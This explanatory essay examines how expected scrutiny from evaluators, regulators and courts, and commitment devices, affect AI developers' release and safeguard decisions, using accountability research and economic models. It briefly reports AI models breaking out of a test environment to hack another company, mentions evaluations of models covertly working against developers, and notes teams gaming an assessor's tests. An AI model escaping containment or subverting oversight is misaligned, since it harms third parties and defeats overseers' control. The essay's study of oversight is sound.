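# How the expectation of later judgment affects what AI developers build and release

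## What it means to build for a later judgment

An AI developer has to decide when to release each model and how much protective work to do first. Outside evaluators, regulators, courts or the public may later judge that decision. Researchers in psychology, economics and public administration have long studied whether expecting to be judged changes what people do, but the question is fairly new for AI developers.

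A team with a finished model might have to choose between releasing it on Friday and spending six weeks on a safeguard, such as a monitor that catches the model when it tries to reach computer systems outside its task. An outside assessor may examine that monitor next year or may never ask about it.

A later judgment is an assessment of a system or a decision, made after the decision by someone other than the people who made it. It can affect the decision only if the team expects it. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) define it with the same elements in *An accountability account*, a review of research on people at work, and add that the evaluation need not ever take place. They treat accountability as a state of mind, so whether a team is accountable in this sense depends on what it expects,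 not on whether anyone later judges it.

Scholars of government tend to define accountability as a relationship between two parties. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes an actor who has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", his word for whoever does the judging. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *The Public Accountability Review* (Schillemans 2013) examined 210 academic papers and found that about three quarters of those with a formal definition kept to a similar minimal consensus, that accountability means answering for past conduct to others with a legitimate claim to answers. Accountability can also affect decisions beforehand because, as Bovens explains, many actors anticipate a negative judgment and adjust their policies to avoid it.

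A commitment device works differently, because it attaches a penalty to a choice in advance. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of a runner who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The threat of losing the money motivates her, so the friend doesn't need an opinion about her training or an explanation from her. The AI team's company could do something similar by promising a customer a refund if it ships without the monitor. The paper calls a device hard when failure means losing real money and soft when it brings only some discomfort, with a spectrum in between.

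A strict definition of a commitment device excludes arrangements meant to influence other people, but a company's public promise about safety is nearly always meant partly for customers or regulators. A looser definition suits companies better. In this sense, a commitment device is an arrangement someone makes in advance to keep to a plan, by making a later choice harder or impossible.

### Who the judges are

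A judgment is "later" if it comes after the decision being judged. When an evaluator tests a model the week before release, the test is a later judgment of the training method and safeguards, which the engineers chose well before, but not of the release itself.

| Judge | What they assess | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Models, safeguards, sometimes the company's safety practices | During training or internal use, before release, after an incident | A critical report, private or public |
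| Regulators | Compliance with rules; business practices | On a schedule, or after a complaint or incident | Investigations, orders, penalties |
| Courts | Whether conduct broke the law | Months or years after the conduct | Damages, penalties, orders to change practices |
| Customers | Whether the product is reliable and safe for them | In use, and when a contract comes up for renewal | Lost sales |
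| The public | Visible harm and broken promises | After an incident or a disclosure | Bad publicity, political pressure |
| People later with better knowledge | Whether the decision was reasonable, given what has since come to light | Years afterwards | Damage to a reputation, or nothing |

Outside evaluators have recently gained much closer access to AI developers' work. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about the same access as its own risk staff (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. But banks have to accept their examiners, while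 outside evaluation of AI companies is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs, which the labs did not invite.

A developer may also have to defend its choices in court months after making them. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), because OpenAI had chosen to test models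 it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had decided how tightly to seal that environment, and the state was now asking a court to condemn the decision and order changes, though no court had yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

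These judges want different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine whether a model could covertly work against its developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. The court will have to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI misled people about its safety. A good monitor would help a great deal with Apollo's question but perhaps only a little with the court's.

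Future people with better knowledge cannot question anyone and may not have been born yet, so they do not meet Bovens's strict definition of a forum. In an earlier chapter, though, Bovens (2005) allows that the significant other to whom someone feels answerable can be a "virtual entity", such as God, one's conscience or the general public. An engineer who wonders how a release will look in twenty years has an audience of this sort, which can influence her only because she cares about its judgment.

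### From a judge to a changed decision

The expectation of later judgment will lead the team to delay a release for the six weeks of work only if the team knows roughly what standard the assessor will apply, believes the assessor may really check, and cares about the consequence. Someone who cares must also be able to change the decision. If any of these conditions is missing, the judgment will still come, but it won't affect what the team does beforehand.

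The standard by which AI developers will be judged is often unclear. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because courts apply detailed standards from statutes and precedent. But California's claims against OpenAI rest on a law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, the doctrine for conduct that harms a whole community. An engineer probably could not have worked out from either one how many barriers to put between a model and the internet.

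Developers fill some of the gap with their own documents. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. A system card describes the tests and safeguards of a particular model and usually comes out with the model. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risks of a developer's models, including those that only its own staff use.

Publishing such a document provides transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. Transparency gives a forum the information it needs, but accountability also requires somebody specific to scrutinise that information and be able to ask questions. METR came closer to this when it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Infobae notes that it did so before it had employee-level access. A company also cannot choose who will use its statements against it. Bonta contends that OpenAI's promises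 about safety and security were deceptive, so statements that OpenAI made to reassure people are now part of the case against it.

The team responds to how likely it thinks a check is. A secret plan to inspect the monitor won't change what the team does on Friday, but a false rumour of an inspection may change it considerably. The team's estimate also depends on experience, and judges do not always use their powers. Schillemans mentions three doctoral projects at Utrecht, including his own, in which the trouble lay with overseers who did not apply sanctions, cared little about the task they had delegated, or left the available mechanisms unused. The research concerned public administration rather than technology companies, but a developer who notices the same behaviour in its own overseers will presumably relax.

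Developers can face consequences other than fines. Bovens distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information by the mere possibility of a sanction, and he counts having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence. Fines can be a minor part of a case. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Reaching $500 million would take 200,000 such penalties, and a court order dictating how OpenAI may test its models could well harm the company more.

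The pressure of later judgment also has to reach someone who can change the decision. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a decision, and some leave before anyone can see that it was a bad one. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The engineer who knows that the monitor is weak may have no say over the Friday release date, and the executive who chose it may have another job by the time the assessor arrives. A court can avoid this problem by holding the company liable as a whole, but the company then has to pass the pressure on to the right people. Florida has tried a more direct route in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026 over alleged harms from ChatGPT (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman, the chief executive, personally liable.

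### What a precaution is worth

Economists reduce much of this to one comparison. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In the version that Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey in *law, public enforcement of*, a risk-neutral person weighs the gain from a harmful act against the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

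For the team with the monitor, the gain from shipping on Friday is the cost it avoids. Call that cost *c*. Let *L* be the loss to the developer if a judge finds a lapse, *p* the chance that a judge looks at all, and *q* the chance that a judge who looks finds the lapse. The loss would come later, and people count later losses for less, so a discount factor δ (a number between 0 and 1) shrinks it. The developer takes the precaution when

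*c* < δ × *p* × *q* × *L*

Suppose δ = 0.8, *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = $500 million. Then the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $40 million. If six weeks of delay and engineering cost less than that, the team builds the monitor. Otherwise, it ships on Friday. These figures are invented to show how the quantities combine.

Small changes in who judges, or when, can change the threshold a lot. An on-site evaluator might raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.6, which would triple the threshold to $120 million. If *p* stayed at 0.2 but judgment came from a lawsuit that took five years, the same yearly discount of 0.8 would cut the threshold to about $16 million. Doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *L*. But Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment, and he adds that none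 of the prominent theories of crime explain why. If that view is right, the reason lies outside this arithmetic, perhaps in people's attitude to risk.

The rule assumes that the precaution removes the loss entirely. In practice, safeguards can fail, and judges sometimes fault people who took proper care. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of judicial error weaken deterrence. Mistaken acquittals lower the expected penalty for carelessness, and mistaken convictions reduce the benefit of taking care. In the example, suppose that a developer who builds the monitor still has a 0.1 chance of an adverse finding if a judge looks. The monitor then lowers the chance of a finding from 0.5 to 0.1, so 0.4 replaces *q* and the threshold drops to $32 million. If the judge cannot tell a good monitor from a bad one, the threshold is zero, however large *L* is.

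*L* also depends on whose loss is counted, since a lapse that does $500 million of damage to other people could cost the developer much less, or much more. To make a developer take the full harm into account, Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of paying. If *p* × *q* = 0.1, the fine for $500 million of harm is $5 billion, even before any discounting. Few defendants can pay that much, which is one argument for penalising the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank, and the state can either fine it for the tank or wait for a spill. The fine for the tank can be smaller because the expected harm from a bad tank is less than the actual harm from a spill.

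The developer may want the monitor anyway. If it would save the company $15 million in outages and repairs, the team will build it at any cost up to $15 million, even without expecting to be judged. Expecting judgment raises that limit to $55 million, so it changes the decision only for monitors that cost between $15 million and $55 million. This makes the effect harder to measure, because a safeguard that appears shortly before an inspection might have been built regardless.

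The arithmetic leaves out much of how people make decisions. Having to explain a decision can change how someone reasons about it, as well as the penalty they attach to a mistake. Hall and colleagues cite findings that accountability weakens some biases and strengthens others. A team can also decide in March to take the six weeks and still ship on the Friday, because people give more weight to immediate rewards than to distant ones (economists call this present bias). The team may also have a quicker option that the rule omits, which is to spend one week making the monitor look good on whatever tests the assessor is likely to run.

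## How expecting to justify a decision changes the decision

A team that expects to defend a release might look harder for weaknesses in its own case, or it might look for arguments its judge would like to hear. Psychologists have tested for both. In a typical experiment, they tell some participants they will have to justify their answers, promise the others anonymity, and compare the two groups. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions, along with some negative ones.

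The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran many of the early studies. He measured how carefully people were thinking with a score called integrative complexity, which is high when someone recognises several sides of an issue and works out how they relate. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), he said that in a president's speeches, qualifiers such as "however" and "although" point to a high score, while words that only add support, such as "moreover", point to a low one.

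### An experiment with four audiences

By the late 1980s, the results were mixed. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise. In some experiments, people who expected to justify themselves weighed the evidence more evenly, while in others they held more stubbornly to their positions. Tetlock's explanation was that people avoid mental effort where they can. If they know what their audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree with it. If they don't know, they have to imagine possible objections, which he called preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it, because they don't want to seem afraid to stand by their views. He called this defensive bolstering.

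*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested these predictions together. Its 325 participants gave their views on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and charging tuition at the University of California. The experimenter promised one group complete confidentiality. Its members did not sign their names, and researchers at a different institution would analyse what they wrote. Everyone else learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some heard nothing about that person's views, some heard that the person was consistently liberal, and some that the person was consistently conservative.

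Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on seven-point scales, while the other half did the reverse. All participants knew before taking a position whether they would have to justify it. The researchers collected the answers before any discussion, so any difference in answers between the audiences came from what people expected.

Two scorers then rated the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. Another scored 5 for considering how victims and criminals would each see the matter and then supporting the penalty only when guilt was certain and the crime especially vicious. Nobody scored 7. Since the scorers rated the structure of the reasoning, people on either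 side of an issue could score high or low.

The table gives the averages. A higher position score means a more liberal position.

| Expected audience | Complexity (wrote first) | Complexity (took a position first) | Position (wrote first) | Position (took a position first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
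| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Not knowing the audience's views made people think in more complex terms, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. Their complexity scores averaged 2.05 on a scale that runs to 7, against 1.56 for people who answered to no one. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A score of 2 falls between recognizing only one side of an issue and recognizing two. The scores also depended somewhat on the participants' politics. Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal argument, which raised the score.

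The average position hardly changed, moving from 4.80 to 4.68. Individuals may have shifted in opposite directions, but there is no sign that the more careful thinking changed the group's overall conclusion. An AI company could likewise get more careful memos from its staff without changing its release date.

Participants who knew the audience's views moved towards them. The average position was 5.49 among those expecting a liberal and 4.37 among those expecting a conservative. The shift all but disappeared among participants who gave their position before listing their thoughts, although Tetlock and colleagues had predicted a quick, almost automatic agreement that would appear in either order. People seem to have moved because they had spent time considering how the other person would see the issue. When the researchers adjusted for the privately listed thoughts, the shift shrank but didn't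 vanish, so it was probably partly for show and partly sincere. A team writing a risk assessment for an assessor with well-known opinions could come to share those opinions in the same way, without noticing that it was trying to please anyone.

Taking a position first reversed the effect of accountability on complexity. People who answered to no one scored 1.64, about the same as when they wrote before taking a position, so committing privately did not make their thinking less complex. People who expected to justify their position scored between 1.32 and 1.47. They had all known about the discussion before taking a position, but this did not prevent the lower scores because they did their thinking afterward.

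### What people know about the judge, and when

Timing also mattered in some of Tetlock's earlier work. In 1983 he had students act as jurors in a murder case. People who read a series of facts often give too much weight to whatever comes first, a bias called the primacy effect. Students who expected to justify their views were less prone to this bias because they stayed willing to revise their first impression. In later studies, accountable people were also less overconfident when they predicted how others would behave.

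*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them, or makes them worse. According to Hall and colleagues' summary of the review, the effect depends largely on whether people learn that they are accountable before or after they decide, and on whether they know what the audience prefers. People who learn beforehand and don't know the audience's preferences usually judge better, because they want to avoid looking foolish. People who learn afterwards tend to look for justifications and excuses.

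An outside judge can accidentally announce a review too late to affect some of the decisions it covers. If a regulator announces in June that it will examine every model released since January, the teams that released in the spring can only defend what they did. A team planning a July release can still change its mind, unless it has already promised the model to customers.

The audience's knowledge also seems to matter. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish justifying one's views to someone who may know as much as oneself from passing them on to someone who knows nothing about the subject. People often make the mistake of attributing someone's behaviour to character and overlooking the pressure that person was under. Expecting to pass on an impression makes this mistake more likely, while expecting to justify the impression makes it less likely. Briefing the press about a model's safety is closer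 to passing on an impression, whereas a team has to justify its views when an experienced evaluator asks how the safeguards work.

Telling people that a decision is important does not have the same effect as making them explain it. Tetlock and colleagues cite a study in which raising the importance of a task increased overconfidence, while accountability reduced it. An executive who tells a team that a release is the biggest in the company's history may therefore make the team more confident but not more careful.

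The participants in the 1989 experiment expected to answer to someone they had not yet talked to, and some of them knew nothing about that person's opinions. Expecting the conversation was enough to change how they thought. But they believed they would talk to a real person later in the same experiment, whereas an engineer who wonders how a release will look in twenty years expects no such conversation.

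Accountability can make people commit further to a decision that is already going badly. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision-makers chose how much more to invest in a failing policy. They were most likely to invest more when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, cites Simonson and Staw (1992) for a similar effect, in which accountability makes people more defensive and more committed to sunk costs (money or effort they have already spent and cannot recover).

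Suppose an AI team has spent four months on a monitor that doesn't work. Starting again with a different design might be the best choice, but then someone has to tell the board that the four months produced nothing. Spending two more months on the old design postpones that conversation. Expecting a visit from an assessor could make the team more reluctant to abandon the design, especially if the person who chose it will also have to explain it.

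### Judging the method or the result

Researchers distinguish outcome accountability, in which people are judged on the results of their decisions, from process accountability, in which they are judged on how they decided. If a team ships without a monitor and nothing goes wrong, a judge who looks only at results would call the decision good, while a judge who looks at how the team decided might call it reckless and lucky.

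Tetlock and Mellers discuss whether American intelligence agencies should judge their analysts on process or on outcomes. The first argument for judging process is that it is fairer, because analysts cannot control events. Analysts judged on outcomes may also play safe by copying everyone else's forecasts, or stick to a bad forecast and insist that they were wrong only about the timing. People can also manipulate outcome measures. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers got a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, so they adjusted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Their earnings rose steadily, but the firm as a whole suffered.

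Outcomes can also mislead when a warning works. Tetlock and Mellers mention the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. If the repairs prevented the failures, the people who predicted trouble look wrong because others acted on their warnings. A developer faces the same problem with any safeguard that succeeds. If the monitor deters or stops every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, an outsider may conclude that the company wasted six weeks.

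The case for judging outcomes is that analysts judged on procedure can spend their effort convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of trying to understand the world. Reviewers may share the same blind spots, or a manager may intimidate them. Judging outcomes gives dissenters some protection, because someone whom colleagues dismiss as careless can still turn out to be right. In an AI company, the dissenter might be an engineer who says that a model is dangerous even though it passed all the required tests.

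*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pools nine experiments and finds no clear overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. When the researchers separated the tasks by complexity, outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations on the six complex tasks, and process accountability did better by 0.96 on the three simple ones.

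If that split is right, it seems to favour judging AI developers by outcomes, since deciding whether to release a new model is not a simple task. But the evidence for the split is weak. Results still varied widely within each set of tasks, and the raters gave the lowest possible complexity score to inventing ideas for a new product. The listed sample sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the stated total is 1,080. Two unrelated experiments are also listed with identical numbers of participants, which looks like a copying error. The pooled result leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), one of the standard studies of process and outcome accountability, because the published paper lacked the necessary data and its authors could not be reached.

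One of the nine experiments ran for ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015, which is much closer to working life than an hour in a laboratory. It took place during the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The researchers recruited 1,850 people and asked them up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. Forecasters could revise their answers until each question closed.

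In the main part of the experiment, everyone took the same 90-minute training course, which taught habits such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability. Under outcome accountability, forecasters' scores depended only on accuracy. Under process accountability, scores depended on how they worked. Half the score was for activity, including how often they updated a forecast and how many links they gave in support, and half was for how useful other forecasters found their explanations. A hybrid group's scores gave accuracy and process equal weight.

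The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Each group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28 under outcome accountability, 0.30 under the hybrid and 0.33 under process accountability. On a question with two possible answers, giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 63% would score about 0.28, and giving it roughly 59% would score about 0.33. The advantage of outcome accountability grew over the season. A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but the researchers had recruited it separately and hadn't assigned people to it at random, so some of that gap may reflect who joined.

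The forecasters under process accountability wrote the most persuasive explanations but were the least accurate of the accountable forecasters. Readers changed a forecast about 10.6% of the times they read one of these explanations, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the outcome group. Those changes improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A regulator therefore has reason not to treat a risk report's persuasiveness as evidence of its accuracy.

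Tournament forecasters learned from their mistakes because each had about three questions close per month on average, all with definite answers. An AI company might release a handful of major models a year, and a weak safeguard can go untested for a long time. A team can learn very little from three uneventful releases about whether it is preventing a disaster that it expects once in a hundred releases. For rare and severe harms, judging the decision process may be the only judgment that comes in time to be useful, even if it is worse for teaching people to forecast.

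A company can also judge people on both their results and whether they followed the rules. Tetlock and Mellers give an example from finance, where some firms let traders pursue high returns within fixed limits on risk. A trader who earns a great deal within the limits does well, but one who breaks them to earn it can be fired. An AI developer could similarly discipline a manager who skipped a required test, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

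Whichever kind of accountability an organisation chooses, it may only change which mistakes people make. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three imaginary analysts who have to identify countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons. All three read the evidence equally well but require different amounts of it before accusing a country. The analyst who requires the least evidence misses the fewest weapons programmes but accuses the most innocent countries.

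Release reviewers could respond to criticism in the same way. Suppose they rate every model's apparent danger from 0 to 100 and block anything above 70. After a scandal, they lower the limit to 40. They will now block more dangerous models and more harmless ones, without being any better at telling them apart. The lower limit may well be worthwhile if a dangerous release does far more harm than a delay. But an outsider who sees more delays can't conclude that the reviewers are judging models more accurately.

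### Students, regulators and advertising staff

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. About 83% of the psychological studies of accountability and judgment took place in a laboratory and 73% used students, according to figures in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, and the effects are consistently larger for students than for professionals. In the 1989 experiment, participants risked only an awkward conversation with a stranger, which is much less serious than a lawsuit. Those who expected the conversation said they were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but also that they were having more fun.

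*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted Tetlock's murder case to a setting familiar to regulators. Participants estimated how likely it was that the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation had mismanaged it. They read 18 pieces of evidence, half incriminating and half favourable, without taking notes or going back. Some participants also read that others would assess their judgment.

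The warning had no effect on either the 86 students or the 77 professional regulators. Conversations afterwards suggested that people had missed or disregarded it. The researchers then ran another experiment with 85 judges and legal professionals. To make the warning harder to ignore, they led some participants to expect that they would have to explain their judgment face to face to peers and professors. These participants remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the others, but they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in connected reasoning instead of listing them as bullet points. Accountability seems to have made them more attentive without changing how they reasoned, which is a smaller benefit than Tetlock and colleagues found.

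After the original warning failed, the researchers strengthened it and also changed the kind of participant, so it isn't certain which change produced the effect. In the study, expertise helped with some errors more than others. Almost half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. But the regulators were at least as likely as the students to give too much weight to whatever they had read last.

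People in the same firm may also respond to accountability in opposite ways. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which employees of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. They gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, received consumer research, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Account managers and research staff who expected to justify their predictions relied more on the research than colleagues who didn't, while creative staff who expected to justify theirs relied on it less.

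The groups probably differed because they had different people in mind. Account managers and researchers work for supervisors who like numbers, while creative departments value empathy and personal judgment. Each group leaned further towards the kind of reasoning that its own superiors would accept. Expecting to justify a prediction also made people more confident in it, whether or not it was accurate. Encouragingly, when the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like, accountable participants relied more on their own judgment, so they had at least paid attention to the quality of the research.

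Employees can influence the people who judge them in ways that participants in an experiment mostly can't. Hall and colleagues summarise a theory that people with political skill manage the impression they make, win trust, and so face less scrutiny. If that also holds for companies, a developer with a good reputation among evaluators might get easier questions than an unknown one. We can't tell from the experiments on individuals whether it does, and they provide little evidence about what happens when fifty people share a decision and none of them expects to answer for it personally.

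### A release meeting

Suppose the team meets on Wednesday to decide whether to ship on Friday or spend six weeks on the monitor, and an outside assessor will examine the decision next year. If the product manager opens the meeting by saying that customers expect the model on Friday, the group already has a position to defend. If someone then reminds the group about the assessor, its members will probably come up with more reasons to ship on Friday.

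It would be better for each person to write down, before anyone proposes a date, what could go wrong without the monitor and what evidence would change their mind. In the 1989 experiment, participants who expected to explain themselves thought more carefully only when they wrote first. The company should also make sure that people have noticed the assessor. They could miss a line in the appendix of a long briefing, just as the Dutch regulators overlooked a similar warning. Naming one person to answer the assessor's questions face to face would come closer to the conditions in which accountability worked.

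The assessor can tell the team roughly what she will examine, which it needs to know, and still keep her opinion to herself. People think more carefully when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. In the 1989 experiment, people knew which four issues they would have to discuss, and those who thought hardest didn't know which side their partner was on. The assessor could say that she will ask how the monitor performs against a model that is trying to evade it, without revealing whether she thinks the answer is worth a six-week delay.

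Agreeing with a known judge can still turn out well. If everyone knows the assessor favours caution, the team may choose the six weeks simply to avoid an argument with her. If she is right about the monitor, the release is safer, even though nobody thought hard about it. But the team may stop looking for problems she hasn't thought of, and a new model may have plenty of those.

The people making the decision also answer to different superiors. A sales manager reports to someone who cares about the launch date, and a safety researcher reports to someone who cares about test results. If the advertising agencies' experience is any guide, telling them all that they must justify themselves could make them disagree more. A shared judge might help, as long as they all care more about her opinion than their own managers'. They would also need to know whether she will evaluate how they reached the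 decision or only its outcome. Staff may also find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake in the safeguards report if the company expects them to update it.

A developer could test whether expecting to justify a release changes its own decisions by picking some teams at random, telling them at the start of a project that they will have to explain the release to an outsider, and comparing how often they and the other teams delay. Recording a team's preferred date before mentioning the outsider would be a poor test, because people who have named a date will want to defend it. With only a few major releases a year, it would take a long time to learn much, but most developers also ship smaller updates and could reasonably start with those.

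## How commitment devices bind a later decision

A team that decides in March, after careful thought, to spend six weeks on its monitor still has to follow through. People often break plans they made sincerely. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions, of whom 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded. Commitment devices are meant to help people keep their plans, but the right kind of device depends on why the plan would have failed.

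### Why a sincere plan fails

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best plan today will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that they generally won't, because people weigh events partly by how far away they are, and that distance keeps shrinking. His example is drinking champagne next 26 September. If he cares about the date only because it is his birthday, it matters as much to him in January as in August. If he cares less about it because it is far off, he will care more as it approaches and may change his plans.

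Discounting the future doesn't by itself make people abandon their plans. Strotz proved that people keep to their plans if they discount all future dates at one constant rate, because the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. The discount factor δ in the rule for when a developer takes a precaution applies a constant rate of this kind, so it can stop a team from ever planning the six weeks, but it can't make the team plan them and then change its mind.

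People do change their minds if they give extra weight to whatever is happening now, which is present bias. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, models it with a formula that Phelps and Pollak had used to describe how one generation treats the next. At time *t*, a person values the present and future as

*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …)

Here *u* is how good or bad each period is, and δ is the ordinary constant discount. The extra factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every future period. If β is 1, the person has no present bias.

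Suppose the six weeks will bring the team 8 units of harm when they arrive, in missed bonuses and angry customers, and 12 units of benefit later. Let β be 0.5, the value Laibson (2018) uses as an illustration in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, with no other discounting.

| When the team decides | Cost of the six weeks | Benefit of the monitor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
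| In March | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | Take the six weeks |
| When the work is due | 8 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | Ship on Friday |

The team learned nothing new about the monitor between March and that Friday. In March both the cost and the benefit were in the future, so β reduced them equally. By that Friday the cost was immediate, so β reduced only the benefit.

A penalty for shipping early can fix this. If the team feels the penalty at once, it must exceed the gap of 2. If the team feels it later, it must exceed 4, because β halves it too. In general, with cost *C* and benefit *B*, an immediate penalty must exceed *C* − β*B* and a later one must exceed (*C* − β*B*)/β.

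Present bias also weakens the deterrent effect of an assessor's judgment if she comes next year, because that judgment is a delayed penalty. If she also has only a one in ten chance of finding the lapse, the penalty has to exceed 40 to deter it. A company could bring some of the consequence forward by requiring whoever approves the Friday release to phone the assessor that day and explain it.

A β of 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic but is probably too low. Laibson's lecture reports an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) in which people divided tedious work between two dates and could later revise the split. They tended to move work from the nearer date to the later one, and the estimated β was 0.927. With that value, the monitor's benefit would still be worth about 11.1 on the Friday, well above the cost of 8, so the team would keep its plan. Present bias of that size would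 make the team break its plan only if the cost were between about 11.1 and 12.

Those estimates describe individuals, but a company can be inconsistent even if none of its managers is, because the managers change. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next brother takes over. Each brother may have stable preferences, but the family's spending plan changes every year. An executive who promises in March to wait for the monitor may have left by the time the six weeks begin, and the successor might care more about the launch.

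### Promises that patient people break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can have good reason to break its promises even if it is patient, well informed and sincere. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. The government can announce that it will never build a dam, but people have little reason to believe it unless a law forbids the houses.

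Customers who rely on a release date can make it harder for a developer to keep a safety commitment. Suppose a developer announces that it will hold back any model that fails a safety test, and a hospital chain redesigns its booking system around the model due in June. In May the model fails. Holding it back would leave the hospitals without a booking system, so releasing it with a hasty patch might be the best choice left. The hospitals could foresee this, which may be why they felt safe relying on the June date.

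Once an invention exists, the public would do best if everyone could use it freely, but inventors who expect to lose their patents will invent less. Similarly, an AI company that offers $50,000 to anyone who gets past its monitor may be tempted not to pay once a researcher has explained the weakness. If researchers expect this, they won't look for weaknesses.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model,

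unemployment = λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation) + the natural rate of unemployment

where λ is a positive constant. If people expect no inflation, the government can reduce unemployment by surprising them with some. But people understand its motives and come to expect the inflation, so the surprise disappears. The country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment as before. A government that couldn't choose inflation freely would do better. In Stokey (2003), *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the author stresses how surprising this was, since the result holds even when all households are identical and have no conflicting goals.

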